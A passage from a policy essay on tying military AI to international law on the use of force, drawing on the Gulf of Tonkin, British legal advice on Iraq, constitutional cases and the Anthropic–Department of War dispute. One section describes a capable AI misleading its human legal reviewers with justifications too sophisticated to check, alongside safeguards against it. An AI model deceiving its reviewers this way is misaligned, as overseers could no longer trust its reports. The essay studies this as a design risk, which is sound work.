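*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, found that models relied too heavily on the findings of national courts, including some that other courts had overturned. The models also analysed proportionality superficially and tended to predict the most common outcome. An AI with the same tendencies could trust its government's account of a use of force and treat an unusual claim as routine.

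### Familiar theories with false facts

Even a system that detected every new theory of self-defence would miss an ordinary claim based on a false report. In August 1964 the United States bombed North Vietnam after American destroyers reported a second attack on them in the Gulf of Tonkin, and it told the Security Council it was acting in self-defence. The second attack almost certainly never happened. But an attack on a state's warships is one of the most familiar grounds for self-defence, so every legal element of the claim would have matched the register.

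Several models would probably have agreed with one another too, because all would have read the same report. The AI would have needed other evidence, such as the ships' raw sonar records or reports from aircraft overhead, and a way to tell whether several messages came from one source.

The detector could make false reports more common, because a government that knows a new theory will go to reviewers has a reason to invent a border attack instead. The designer should therefore include test cases in which the legal claim is familiar but the attack never happened, and score them separately from the detector's results on new theories.

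## Sending a new theory to human reviewers

An AI that detects a new theory of self-defence still does not know whether the theory is right. If it decided for itself, it could help start a war or abandon a country under attack, based on a reading of the law that nobody else shares. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an agent too ready to act on unorthodox conclusions could threaten the stability of the legal order, and they expect capable agents to consult lawyers in hard cases.

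But if those lawyers work for the deploying government, escalation returns the cases that the outside authority has not settled to that government's own interpretation of the law. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly argues that rules written by the deploying organization alone can limit what an agent can reach but do not settle the authority under which it acts. The American government dismissed its senior military lawyers in 2025, and a government that can do that can also choose reviewers who will agree with it.

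### The British legal advice on Iraq

Britain's preparations for the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how review by a government's own lawyers can go. No AI took part, but the lawyers had to judge the revival argument, which no court had settled. The Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action* reconstructs what they did from internal papers and testimony:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 November 2002 | The Security Council adopts Resolution 1441 |
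| 11 November | Attorney General Peter Goldsmith tells the prime minister's office he is "not at all optimistic" about the legality of war without a further resolution, and offers to advise at once |
| 14 January 2003 | He gives Prime Minister Tony Blair a draft, which the foreign and defence secretaries do not receive |
| 27 February | After talks with British and American officials, he says there is a "reasonable case" for war without a further resolution |
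| 7 March | His formal advice repeats this, but calls a further resolution the safest course |
| 13 March | He concludes that the "better view" is that war would be lawful |
| 20 March | The invasion begins |

The Foreign Office's lawyers had reached the opposite conclusion. In January Michael Wood, their head, warned Foreign Secretary Jack Straw that using force without the Council's authority "would amount to the crime of aggression". Straw replied, "I note your advice, but I do not accept it." He argued that international law was uncertain and that no international court would resolve the question as a domestic court might. Wood later told the Iraq Inquiry that lawyers should be more scrupulous because no court would correct them.

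Goldsmith defended the lawyers' right to give unwelcome advice, but the decision was his. His formal advice of 7 March acknowledged that a court might well disagree with the "reasonable case". This worried the head of the armed forces, Admiral Michael Boyce, who wanted a clear yes or no before he sent troops to fight. On 13 March Goldsmith decided on a yes, and his office confirmed it to the Ministry of Defence the next day. He later explained that he had found no further legal arguments but had answered "a different question", whether the war would be lawful, not just whether there was a reasonable case for it. He denied that the consequences for the government had influenced him.

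The answer also depended on whether Iraq had in fact failed to take its final opportunity to comply. Goldsmith had advised that this needed hard evidence and that the weapons inspectors' views would be highly significant. On 14 March his office asked Blair to confirm that Iraq was in further breach, and Blair's office replied the next day that this was Blair's "unequivocal view". The Iraq Inquiry could not establish what grounds Blair relied on, and found that he had neither requested nor received considered advice on the evidence. Goldsmith, the reviewer, had therefore let the person who wanted his approval certify the fact on which it depended.

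Elizabeth Wilmshurst, one of Wood's deputies, resigned on 18 March, but this did not stop the war, which began two days later. She already knew the argument, recalling in a statement that she had advised in 1998 on military action to enforce Iraq's obligations. In her minute, published as the *Wilmshurst Resignation Letter* (2005), she regretted that she could not agree that force was lawful without a second resolution. A passage on Goldsmith's change of mind stayed blanked out until 2005, according to JURIST's *UK government under pressure over Iraq war legal advice* (2005). That year, the government told Parliament that resigning had been "an honourable course", according to Lords Hansard (2005).

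The Iraq Inquiry did not rule on whether the invasion was legal. Its chairman, John Chilcot, said the government had decided it had a legal basis in circumstances that were "far from satisfactory", according to Scottish Legal News' *Iraq Inquiry*. Cabinet ministers received the government's position without the conflicting arguments, and they showed little interest in questioning it.

Suppose a British AI had sent the revival argument to reviewers. In January the Foreign Office lawyers would have told it to refuse, and in mid-March the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, would have told it to proceed, though the Security Council's resolutions had not changed in between. Goldsmith may have been right to change his mind after learning more about how diplomats had negotiated Resolution 1441, and a good reviewer should be able to change their mind. But the AI would have received only his final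 approval, without learning that every Foreign Office lawyer working on the question disagreed.

### Four kinds of reviewer

A designer could keep executive lawyers as the reviewers or look further from the government. The ratings below are judgments about typical arrangements:

| Reviewer | Independence | Access to secrets | Speed | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive lawyers | Low | Full, if ministers share the files | Hours, if ministers want an answer | Strong for the top lawyer, weak for the rest |
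| Legislative committee | Moderate, less if the government controls its majority | Partial | Days or weeks | Usually none |
| Independent national panel | Fairly high | Only if members have clearance | Days or weeks | Usually advisory |
| Panel with foreign or international members | Highest | Least | Weeks or longer | Only if a treaty or law grants it |

Executive lawyers are fast only in principle. Goldsmith offered to give his advice in November but formally delivered it 116 days later, because the prime minister's office had not wanted it sooner. The written instructions he received made clear that he should not respond immediately.

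A legislative committee would bring in people whom the executive cannot dismiss, including members of the opposition. But it can review only what the government shows it. In March 2003 members of several British parties asked to see the Attorney General's advice before voting on the war. By convention such advice is confidential unless a minister releases it, and they received a short statement instead. Legislators also answer a different question from lawyers. Goldsmith had told Straw that a vote in the House of Commons would not affect the war's legality under international law. A committee might therefore be better at testing the evidence for an attack than at judging a new legal theory.

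The Netherlands has a model for the third kind. Its Advisory Committee on Public International Law consists of independent experts, mostly academics, who advise both the government and parliament and can take up a subject on their own initiative. The foreign minister also has an external adviser on international law, a role first held by the law professor André Nollkaemper. The Netherlands created the post after an official inquiry concluded in 2010 that the Security Council's resolutions had not authorized the invasion of Iraq. In February 2003 Straw had cited Dutch government lawyers, as he understood their position, in support of the opposite view. An AI should therefore check claims about what foreign lawyers think with the lawyers themselves.

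Neither Dutch body can stop a military operation, and neither was set up to answer an AI's questions within hours. A designer who copied them would need to add a duty roster and members with security clearance. The government's role in appointments would remain a weakness, though long, non-renewable terms would reduce it. Secrecy would be less of a problem than one might expect, because the argument over Resolution 1441 was about a published text, and a panel without clearance could have judged most of it.

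The fourth kind, such as the treaty tribunal that *Treaty-Following AI* proposes, would be the hardest for a government to control. Its members would rarely be allowed to see the intelligence behind an urgent request, and some might come from states with an interest in the outcome. The AI could partly get around these problems by asking an abstract question, such as whether a state may strike an armed group in a country that has tried and failed to stop it. The members could answer without being told the target, but they could infer the plan if only one crisis in the world fit the description.

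The most promising arrangement would probably have an international panel rule on invented cases in peacetime and an independent national panel decide urgent ones. Executive lawyers would argue the government's case but would not have the final word. The national panel would not need power over the government, because the AI could withhold its help until the panel approved, and the government would remain free to act without the AI.

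### What the AI hands over

Reviewers can't judge a theory well if the referral contains only the government's case. The AI should send the claim, the closest precedents, the strongest contrary reading and the disputed facts. For Iraq in early 2003, the file might have looked like this:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claim | Iraq's breaches revive the 1990 authorization, and the Council need not decide anything further |
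| Closest precedents | The 1998 air strikes on Iraq, with the legal advice behind them and other governments' reactions |
| Strongest contrary reading | The Council kept for itself the decision on what should follow a breach |
| Disputed facts | Whether Iraq had failed to cooperate, with the inspectors' own reports attached |

The file should also state the standard reviewers should apply. The same lawyer gave different answers within a week to "Can one make a reasonable case?" and "Is this the better reading?" A decision to start a war should meet at least the second standard, and the AI should not treat an answer to the first question as approval. Reviewers should give written reasons and record any dissent.

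A capable AI could also mislead the people it consults. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that an agent's legal justifications may become so sophisticated that reviewers can't detect the flaws, and asks what skills lawyers would need to spot them. It adds that lawyers from different specialties may favour different rules, which is a reason not to choose only military lawyers for a panel. A designer could have a separate model write the contrary reading, link every quotation to the original document, and withhold the AI's recommendation until the reviewers have recorded their initial views. These precautions would help less if both models overlooked the same flaws.

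The AI should send the file directly to the reviewers. If the file went through the official who wanted the operation, that official could delay it or remove the inconvenient parts. The AI should also recognize a reworded request as the same one. Franklin Berman, Wood's predecessor, told the Iraq Inquiry that letting ministers "shop around" for the most convenient legal view would lead to chaos.

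### What happens while the AI waits

Waiting has very different costs for a country under fire and for one planning an intervention. A familiar case, such as defence against an invading army, needs no referral. For new theories, a designer might set limits like these, where the exact times are only illustrative:

| Situation | What the AI does meanwhile | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
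| An attack is under way | Intercepts missiles, warns civilians, helps defend the state's own territory | 1 hour | Helps strike only the weapons that are firing, then refers the case again within a day |
| An attack has ended and another is possible | Helps guard the border and gathers evidence | 3 days | Keeps withholding help with strikes abroad |
| The government plans an operation | Analyses the situation and gives candid advice, but does not help put the plan into effect | 30 days | Keeps withholding help |

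In the first case, the AI may do a little more if the reviewers don't answer, so they cannot disarm the state by failing to respond. In the others, what the AI may do stays the same, so a government gains nothing by keeping the panel understaffed. The review period for a planned operation should start only when the reviewers have the complete file. Otherwise, a government could use up the time by withholding evidence.

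The one-hour rule is the easiest to abuse. A government could invent an attack and make sure nobody was available to review it. The AI would again need its own evidence of the attack, and the permission should end when the firing stops.

For planned operations, the date of the referral matters as much as the deadline. British forces began deploying towards Iraq in January 2003, two months before the final legal advice. Blair told the Iraq Inquiry that revealing doubts about the British position early that year would have been "a political catastrophe". Reviewers who receive a question after deployment has begun know that if they answer no, the troops would have to be recalled. The AI should send the referral when the government first sets a start date or orders troops to move, and preferably before the government has promised anything to an ally.

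### Reviewers who approve everything, and reviewers with too much to do

A high approval rate may mean that the reviewers are careless or that the requests are good. The American court that approves secret surveillance refused only 11 of almost 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. Critics took this as proof that the court was a rubber stamp, but its presiding judge replied in 2013 that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in about a quarter of the cases in a three-month sample.

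Test requests would be better evidence. The designer could occasionally send the panel an invented operation that is plainly unlawful under the chosen authority. If careful reviewers catch four out of five of these, they would miss three in a row only 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so a panel that missed three in a row would almost certainly not be reading the files properly. Someone outside the panel would have to keep a list of the tests and make sure that approving one could not set off a real operation.

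Overload can make reviewers careless, especially since most of the alarms they receive will be false. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, the detector sent 59 to reviewers. At four hours each, the panel would need 236 hours, or almost 30 eight-hour days. But if those requests rested on only five legal theories, the panel could review each theory once and finish in two and a half days. The AI should therefore group referrals by theory and put planned first strikes ahead of minor requests. It should never raise its threshold for escalation because the queue is long, or a government could get a doubtful operation through by flooding the panel with trivial requests.

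### Whether an approval becomes precedent

Grouping requests by theory raises the question of how long an answer lasts. If one approval settled the matter, a government could obtain it in a sympathetic case and reuse it in a much weaker one. This risk appears in the British advice, where Goldsmith pointed out that British forces had joined operations in Iraq in 1998 and Kosovo in 1999 although earlier Attorneys General had considered their legality "no more than reasonably arguable". Past practice helped make a weak standard seem acceptable for a much larger war.

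There is a good case for relying on some precedent, because reviewers who began afresh each time would be slow and might treat similar requests differently. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that its tribunal's rulings build up into case law from which agents could eventually work out answers on their own. But such a body can outgrow its mandate. The paper gives the example of the World Trade Organization, whose judges came to play a large part in interpreting its founding agreement, although the text had reserved that role for a body of member states.

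A designer could make a decision's weight as precedent depend on who made it. Published rulings by an international tribunal that the state has accepted could guide later cases. An approval by national reviewers would cover only the operation described in the file, and would lapse after a set period or when the facts changed. The AI would still list the theory as open after such an approval, because otherwise the government's own panel could gradually rewrite the outside authority's law.

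Refusals should last longer, so that the government can't resubmit a rejected plan every week until a different reviewer is on duty. New evidence or a change in the law would reopen the question. A refusal could still be wrong, and an AI that never reconsidered it would repeat the mistake in the next war. The full panel should therefore be able to overturn a refusal, provided it publishes its reasons.

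## Constitutional and sovereignty objections

A government might have no power to adopt a restraint, even one that would work perfectly. Lawyers may object that the constitution forbids tying the armed forces' AI to an outside authority, and voters may object that doing so gives foreigners a say in their defence. How serious these objections are depends on the country, the authority and who imposes the restraint.

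### Giving up a power or limiting a tool

The constitutional objection has three premises:

1. The constitution gives decisions about force to national organs, such as a president and a legislature.
2. Tying military AI to an outside authority hands part of those decisions to a foreign body.
3. The constitution does not let the national organs hand them over.

The first premise is true of the United States. Its Constitution lets Congress declare war and raise armies, makes the president commander in chief, and gives no role to any foreign body.

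The second premise is more doubtful. If an AI refuses to help, the president can still order the operation and officers can still plan it without the AI, so the outside authority does not command anyone. The United States gave up chemical weapons by treaty without giving the other parties a share in command of its army.

But the comparison gets weaker as the armed forces come to depend on AI, because a refusal could then amount to a veto. To keep the restraint constitutional, a legislature could require the forces to keep enough trained planners to operate without AI and to hold regular exercises without it. However, those planners could also prepare an unlawful war, which limits what the restraint can prevent.

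### Medellín and the Justice Department's opinions

*Medellín v. Texas* supports the third premise. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. The police had not told him that he could contact his consulate, although a treaty required them to. In 2004, the International Court of Justice ruled in *Avena* that American courts had to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans, including his. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply.

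On 25 March 2008 the Supreme Court held that neither the judgment nor the president's memorandum was federal law that overrode Texas procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Can the President Compel Domestic Enforcement of an International Tribunal’s Judgment?* Texas executed Medellín that August. According to Crook's *Supreme Court overturns presidential directive seeking to implement ICJ decision*, the Court ruled six to three, mainly on the ground that the treaties involved, including the UN Charter, were not "self-executing", which means that American courts could not enforce them without further legislation.

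Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the decisions of the International Court of Justice in cases to which it is a party. If a state does not comply, the other party can go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. In Medellín v. Texas, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that making those decisions automatically enforceable in domestic courts would eliminate "the option of noncompliance" and weaken the political branches' ability to decide whether and how to comply.

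A restraint tied to the Court's case law would remove that option wherever the government needed its AI. But *Medellín* concerns the effect a foreign judgment has by itself. The justices accepted, according to ASIL, that *Avena* bound the United States internationally, and treated its effect at home as a question of domestic law, which Congress can settle by statute. The ruling is therefore a good argument against assuming that an American AI must follow the Court, but a weak argument against a law requiring it to do so.

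A president could probably impose the restraint by order, without Congress, because telling the armed forces how to use their software is very different from telling state judges to change their procedures. But the next president could cancel the order just as easily.

The executive branch's lawyers have gone further than the Supreme Court. In an opinion of 21 June 1989, the Justice Department (1989) concluded that the FBI may arrest people abroad for breaking American law even if the arrest contravenes customary international law. It added that treaty provisions that Congress has not put into effect, "such as Article 2(4)" of the UN Charter, do not prevent such arrests either. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the opinion reversed a Carter-era ruling and that some officials called it "the President's snatch authority". William Barr, who wrote the opinion, conceded to a House subcommittee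 that such an arrest without the other state's consent would violate customary international law, but claimed that the president could order it anyway.

The department's opinion on the seizure of Nicolás Maduro also separates domestic from international legality. The 22-page opinion, dated 23 December 2025, found that the operation would not be a war in the constitutional sense and would serve "important national interests" (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The department released a heavily redacted version on 13 January 2026. Pompilio (2026), in *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*, says it argued that the operation also complied with international law. Lee writes that the opinion "explicitly punts" on that question, and this reading fits better with the lawyers' statement that they had reached no definitive conclusion.

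The opinion did concede, in a passage the Church of the Brethren quotes, that the raid would be "an armed conflict under international law". Just Security adds that the lawyers set out the constitutional arguments without deciding even that question, and left the decision to the president. Duroy (2026), in *Hypocrisy Implies a Moral Code*, finds that the administration's public statements also dealt only marginally with international law and focused on Maduro's crimes and domestic authority.

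Executive lawyers could use these opinions to argue that, if the president may override the Charter, software that obstructs this is defective. But the 1989 opinion relies on Congress not having put Article 2(4) into effect, and a statute tying military AI to the Charter would partly do so. A president who wanted to ignore the statute would have to claim that Congress cannot limit the commander in chief's tools, although the Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces. That claim would be more plausible if the AI stopped in the middle of a battle than if it refused before the operation began, because presidents have long denied that Congress may direct operations in the field.

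### The limits on delegation

Congress must also avoid giving away its power to make law. It may let a federal agency fill in the details of a statute if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but giving such power to a private or foreign body is more doubtful. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group wanted the Environmental Protection Agency to follow limits on a pesticide that the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, had agreed on after the United States joined. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to treat those later decisions as binding law, partly because doing so would raise constitutional doubts.

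The choice between a fixed and a moving reference has constitutional consequences. If Congress adopts the International Law Association's 2018 report as published, Congress has chosen every rule in it, but if it adopts the report "as revised from time to time", a private committee can change American law. Adopting future Council resolutions, Assembly findings and judgments raises the same difficulty.

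Congress might be able to avoid this objection, because the Supreme Court has let it make a law's effect depend on a later event since 1813. A statute could require military AI to escalate requests to American reviewers when they would further an operation the General Assembly has found unlawful. Congress would have written the rule, and the Assembly's vote would only trigger it. No court has ruled on such a statute, and it would be more open to challenge if it required the AI to refuse those requests outright.

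### Germany and Italy

In Germany the third premise is much weaker. Article 24 of the Basic Law, the country's constitution, allows the federation to transfer sovereign powers to international organizations and to accept limits on its sovereignty when it joins a system of collective security. Article 25 makes the general rules of international law part of federal law and ranks them above ordinary statutes. Article 26 makes acts intended to disturb peaceful relations between nations unconstitutional, above all preparing a war of aggression, and requires the legislature to criminalize them.

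German courts have treated the right at issue in *Medellín* differently. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court held that German criminal courts must take account of how the International Court of Justice interprets the treaty on consular assistance, and it did not require a new statute first.

Even so, Germany decides for itself whether to deploy its army. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that German forces may join armed operations under the UN or NATO, but that the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, must normally approve each one in advance. In 2009 it added that Germany could not give up this requirement to the European Union. A system that made German forces join every operation the Security Council authorized would therefore violate the requirement. It would be compatible with the requirement for a system to withhold help from operations that had no basis in international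 law, because parliament's consent would still be needed for any deployment.

Article 11 of Italy's constitution rejects war as an instrument of aggression and accepts the limitations of sovereignty that a peaceful world order may need, but only "on conditions of equality with other States". An Italian critic could argue that a restraint binding only Italy fails this condition. A supporter could answer that the ban on aggression already binds every state equally, and that the restraint merely helps Italy comply with it.

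Italian judges have also refused to follow the International Court of Justice. In 2012 that court held that Germany was immune from lawsuits in Italy by victims of Nazi war crimes. Two years later Italy's Constitutional Court declined to give effect to the ruling because it would have denied the victims any access to a court. Even a constitution open to international law may protect some rights from an outside authority's decisions. An AI is unlikely to violate such rights by refusing to help start a war, but it might if it left citizens undefended.

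### Major Pfaff's software

A German court has considered whether a soldier may refuse to work on software that might support an unlawful war. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff was helping to develop administrative and logistics software for the armed forces. He asked whether the work might support the invasion of Iraq, and refused to continue when his superior could not rule it out. A lower military court demoted him to captain, but the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him on 21 June 2005.

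The judges relied on freedom of conscience, which Article 4 of the Basic Law protects. They asked whether Pfaff's conviction was serious and did not require him to be right about the war. But they also found grave legal doubts about both the invasion and Germany's support for it, which included guarding American bases and letting American aircraft use German airspace. They described limits on military orders that do not depend on conscience. For example, an order does not bind a soldier if carrying it out would be a crime or would breach Article 26 or the general rules of international law.

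The reasoning about conscience does not carry over to an AI, because freedom of conscience belongs to people. It also suited a case in which the judges could question a man about his motives. The limits on orders apply more readily to an AI, since they concern what an order requires, regardless of who receives it. A German legislature could cite these limits as a reason to build the restraint, although the ruling does not oblige it to.

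Pfaff's own standard would be a bad one for a military AI. He refused work that might support the war, and an AI that did the same would soon stop handling payroll and spare parts, because it could not rule out that they supported a war. The army could give one officer's task to somebody else, and the court expected it to look for such alternatives. When thousands of copies of one model refuse the same task, there may be no one else to do it. An AI should therefore refuse a task on these grounds only if the task is more directly linked to the use of force, such as planning or launching an operation.

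The Pfaff case shows that a restraint is incomplete if it checks only the deploying state's own wars. Germany sent no troops to invade Iraq, but Pfaff was worried about helping an ally that did. A German AI asked to schedule refuelling for another country's bombers should also check whether their mission is legal.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

A developer could also impose limits without a statute or treaty. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War over such limits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the department told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal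 autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply its models without restrictions, and threatened otherwise to declare it a supply chain risk or compel it under the Defense Production Act. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, refused on 26 February, but accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

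Anthropic's case is the closest test so far, because the Department of War (DoW) objected to terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". An AI that followed the *Nicaragua* judgment instead of the national interpretation would impose that kind of constraint. However, neither of Anthropic's limits concerned the decision to go to war, and no outside authority was involved.

The department also held it against Anthropic that one of its executives had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeal ruling at length, a senior official wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.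 A department that treats one such question as a security risk is unlikely to buy software designed to raise similar questions.

The courts have so far split:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refuses to suspend one designation while the case continues |
| 27 August | Federal district court in San Francisco | Sets aside the other designation and the wider bans |
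| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upholds the first designation, 2 to 1 |
| 13 October | Federal appeals court in Washington | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing, and misused a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The usage limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the department had it. But nobody disputed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

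The appeals court applied a broader 2018 law, which covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas also cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law covers only subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront" restrictions.

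If the majority's reading stands, a developer that trained its models to refuse unlawful wars could be excluded even if it announced the restraint and meant well. Henderson's reading would protect an announced restraint but probably not a hidden one, which gives developers another reason to publish any such restraint.

Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

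The department's defenders make a serious case against letting suppliers limit lawful military uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but says that a supplier that keeps control over such uses creates uncertainty in operations. In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer warned at the May hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines". A restraint with published rules and a slow procedure for changing them would partly address that worry, but not Blanche's objection,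 because voters did not choose Anthropic to set limits on their army.

Competition weakens the limits a developer sets, even if the developer wins in court. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department as soon as Anthropic was out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then told employees that they might think one strike was good and another bad, but they "don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC report quoted by Techdirt.

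### Legislature, treaty or developer

Blanche's objection has much less force against a restraint that elected politicians have adopted. The three possible sources differ in whose consent they have and how a government can get out of them:

| Imposed by | Whose consent | How the government can end it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Elected members | Repeal the law | The executive may dispute the law or evade it |
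| Treaty | The states that ratify it | Withdraw after the notice period | Slow to negotiate and hard to verify |
| Developer | Its owners and managers | Buy another model | The government can punish or replace the developer |

The Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, wants Congress to legislate through the annual defence bill. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating the documents in which companies set out their models' values raises First Amendment problems. A specification for what the army buys should raise fewer such problems than a rule for every model a company publishes, because the government would be describing its own purchase.

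A treaty can bind several armies at once, as in the proposal for treaty-following AI. In the United States, the treaty would probably also need a statute, because after *Medellín v. Texas* a court might not enforce it without one.

### A rival's vote

A constitutional restraint may still be unwise. According to one sovereignty objection, decisions about defence should belong to the people who will suffer if they go wrong. An outside authority gives a rival a vote on those decisions, so on this view no sensible state would accept one.

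The second premise depends heavily on the authority:

| Authority | A rival's influence | Accountability to the state's voters |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council, if its permission is required | High, since one permanent member can refuse | Indirect, if the government has a seat |
| General Assembly, if it can only stop an operation | Limited, since the rival needs two thirds of the votes | Indirect, through one vote in 193 |
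| Regional organization | High if the rival is a powerful member, low if it is outside | Indirect, through the government's vote |
| International Court of Justice | Low, with at most one judge of any nationality | Very weak |
| Expert restatement | Almost none once the text is fixed | None, except through those who adopt it |

The objection is strongest against a test that requires Security Council authorization, because a rival could veto an operation. If the AI exempts self-defence and operations validly invited by the host state, as it should, the veto blocks only operations that the UN Charter already forbids without the Council's permission. Supporters can say that the state accepted this limit when it joined the UN, so the rival gains no new right.

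In practice, however, the rival does gain something. Governments have gone to war without the Security Council's authorization, as NATO's members did over Kosovo, and a restraint on the AI would make that harder. Defenders of the restraint can reply that the state would have consented in advance to give up some freedom to break its promise. That is still a sacrifice, and citizens who think the Kosovo campaign was right have a good reason to oppose it.

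### Restrained states and unrestrained enemies

The asymmetry objection assumes that AI gives armies a large advantage, that a restrained state will sometimes have to fight without AI, and that its enemies will not. The first assumption is increasingly plausible. The second needs qualifying, because a restraint that worked perfectly would not impede lawful defence. The harm to a law-abiding state comes from wrong refusals and delay.

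How those mistakes are distributed matters as much as how common they are. Suppose an army under attack needs 500 lawful strikes and the AI wrongly refuses 1 percent of the time. If the AI checks each strike separately and its mistakes are independent, the army loses about 5 strikes. If it checks the whole operation once, the army has a 1 percent chance of losing all 500 and otherwise loses none. A general would fear the second system far more, even though the average loss is the same. To limit that risk, a state could let commanders override a refusal while its own territory is under attack, and have reviewers examine every override afterwards.

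This objection is strongest against the authority that permits the least force. Requiring UN Security Council authorization for every use of force would be the worst option, but the International Court of Justice's high threshold for an armed attack could also hurt a state that faces repeated small raids.

It would help if rivals accepted the same restraint, but each side would have to verify the other's compliance, and a government could show inspectors a restrained model while its generals used another. States might exchange the results of tests on invented cases, but these would prove little about a system that inspectors never see. A treaty could let a party suspend its commitments on AI if another party cheated, but the UN Charter's ban on the use of force would still apply, regardless of which AI systems the other side used.

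### Voters and the right to withdraw

The accountability objection is that people who decide on war should answer to voters, and voters cannot remove a judge in The Hague or the author of a manual. The objection is strongest against the Court and expert restatements, which are also the authorities that give a rival the least influence. A designer who replaces the Council with a fixed text to avoid a foreign veto therefore makes the accountability problem worse.

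Democracies let unelected judges stop elected governments, so the premise that no unelected body should have that power is too broad. But national judges work under a constitution that voters can amend, and the country's legislature takes part in appointing most of them. An outside authority would come closest to this if the legislature chose it openly and could withdraw from the arrangement.

The right to leave needs a notice period, or a government could drop the restraint just before a war. In April 1984, three days before Nicaragua sued, the United States told the International Court of Justice that it would no longer accept cases about Central America, with immediate effect. The Court held the United States to the six months' notice it had promised in 1946.

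The length of the notice period matters. The invasion of Iraq began 132 days after the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441. If Britain had given notice on the day of that resolution, a three-month period would have expired before the war began, but a six-month period would not have. A long period leaves a newly elected government bound by its predecessor's choice for a while, but that seems tolerable if the AI can still help to repel an attack in the meantime.

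Notice should also expire if a government doesn't use it. In March 1993, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, and suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and said it would leave the next day. A state that could save up notice this way could keep its restraint through years of peace and then drop it with one day's warning.
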